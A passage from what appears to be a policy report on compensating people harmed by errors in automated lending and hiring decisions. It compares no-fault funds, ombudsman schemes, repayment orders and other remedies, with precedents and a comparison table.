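A no-fault fund pays without anyone having to establish liability, which insurance normally requires. New Zealand has run a no-fault scheme for accidents since 1974. It pays injured workers 80% of their lost earnings and accepts about two million claims a year in a country of about five million people. In return, injured people generally give up the right to sue for compensation.

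The American fund for vaccine injuries is a closer model for automated decisions because it covers a defined risk. A tax of 75 cents per dose for each disease the vaccine prevents pays for the fund, which has paid out more than $5 billion since 1988. The law lists injuries and time limits, and someone whose injury fits the list does not have to prove that the vaccine caused it.

A fund for lending could list errors in the same way, starting with the appearance of another person's debts in an applicant's file. The bank would report the address error, and the fund would match it to the list and pay each of the 150 applicants a fixed sum. If that sum were £10,000 and the bank had handled 200,000 applications in those two years, a levy of £7.50 per application would cover the payments.

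The usual objection is that companies take less care when a fund or insurer pays for their mistakes. Charging higher contributions to companies with more errors would restore some of the incentive, but it would also give them a reason to hide errors, so a fund needs the disclosure duty as well. Insurers may also be unwilling to cover AI. In 2025 several American insurers sought permission to exclude AI claims from ordinary company policies. If insurers won't offer cover, making it compulsory would require a state-backed insurer or a shared pool, like the one British motor insurers use to pay the victims of uninsured drivers.

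### How the proposals compare

Where a proposal has no settled deadline, the table uses one from its precedent.

| Proposal | Who may claim? | Against whom? | Before which body? | On what proof? | By when? | For what remedy? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open records | The person the decision is about | The deployer | The deployer first, then a regulator or court | Proof of identity | One month, as for personal data | A copy of the record |
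| Notice of errors | No claim needed | The deployer | A regulator, if the deployer stays silent | None, as the deployer has found the error | 60 days, as for car recalls | An explanation and apology |
| Correction of similar cases | No claim needed | The deployer, with the provider's help | A regulator, if the deployer does not act | None beyond the identified error | To be set | A new decision or refund |
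| AI ombudsman | The affected person | The organisation that decided | The ombudsman | A complaint, which the ombudsman investigates | Eight weeks for the organisation's reply | Correction or capped compensation |
| Repayment order | No claim needed to start the case | The company that broke the rules | The regulator, then a tribunal | A breach and losses across a group | Set in the order | Repayment or correction |
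| Representative complaint | An approved body | A company or a whole market | The regulator | Evidence of a pattern | 90 days for a response | An investigation, which may lead to an order |
| No-fault fund | People with a listed loss | The fund | The fund's assessors, then a tribunal | The listed error and the loss | Set by the scheme | A fixed payment |

Parliament could adopt the first three proposals, and representative complaints, without settling whether the provider or the deployer is liable. These measures require the bank to hand over information and redo its own decisions, or let someone else report a problem. Repayment orders also avoid the question of liability when a company only has to return money it took, such as overcharged interest. Compensation for the lost house would raise that question, because the bank never had that money and could argue that the software company should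 pay.

Under an AI ombudsman, a finance customer would complain about the bank, which could then pursue its supplier. Outside finance, Parliament would have to choose whom the customer complains about. A no-fault fund would avoid disputes about blame in each case, but Parliament would still have to decide whether banks or software companies pay the levy, and both would lobby hard over that decision.

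The easiest proposals to adopt also put most of the work on deployers, which the Joint Committee objected to. A large bank can manage this work, but a small employer using hiring software bought from a provider may not be able to search for similar errors because the provider holds the data and controls the model. Requiring the provider to run the search at its own expense would solve that problem without making the provider liable for the candidates' losses.
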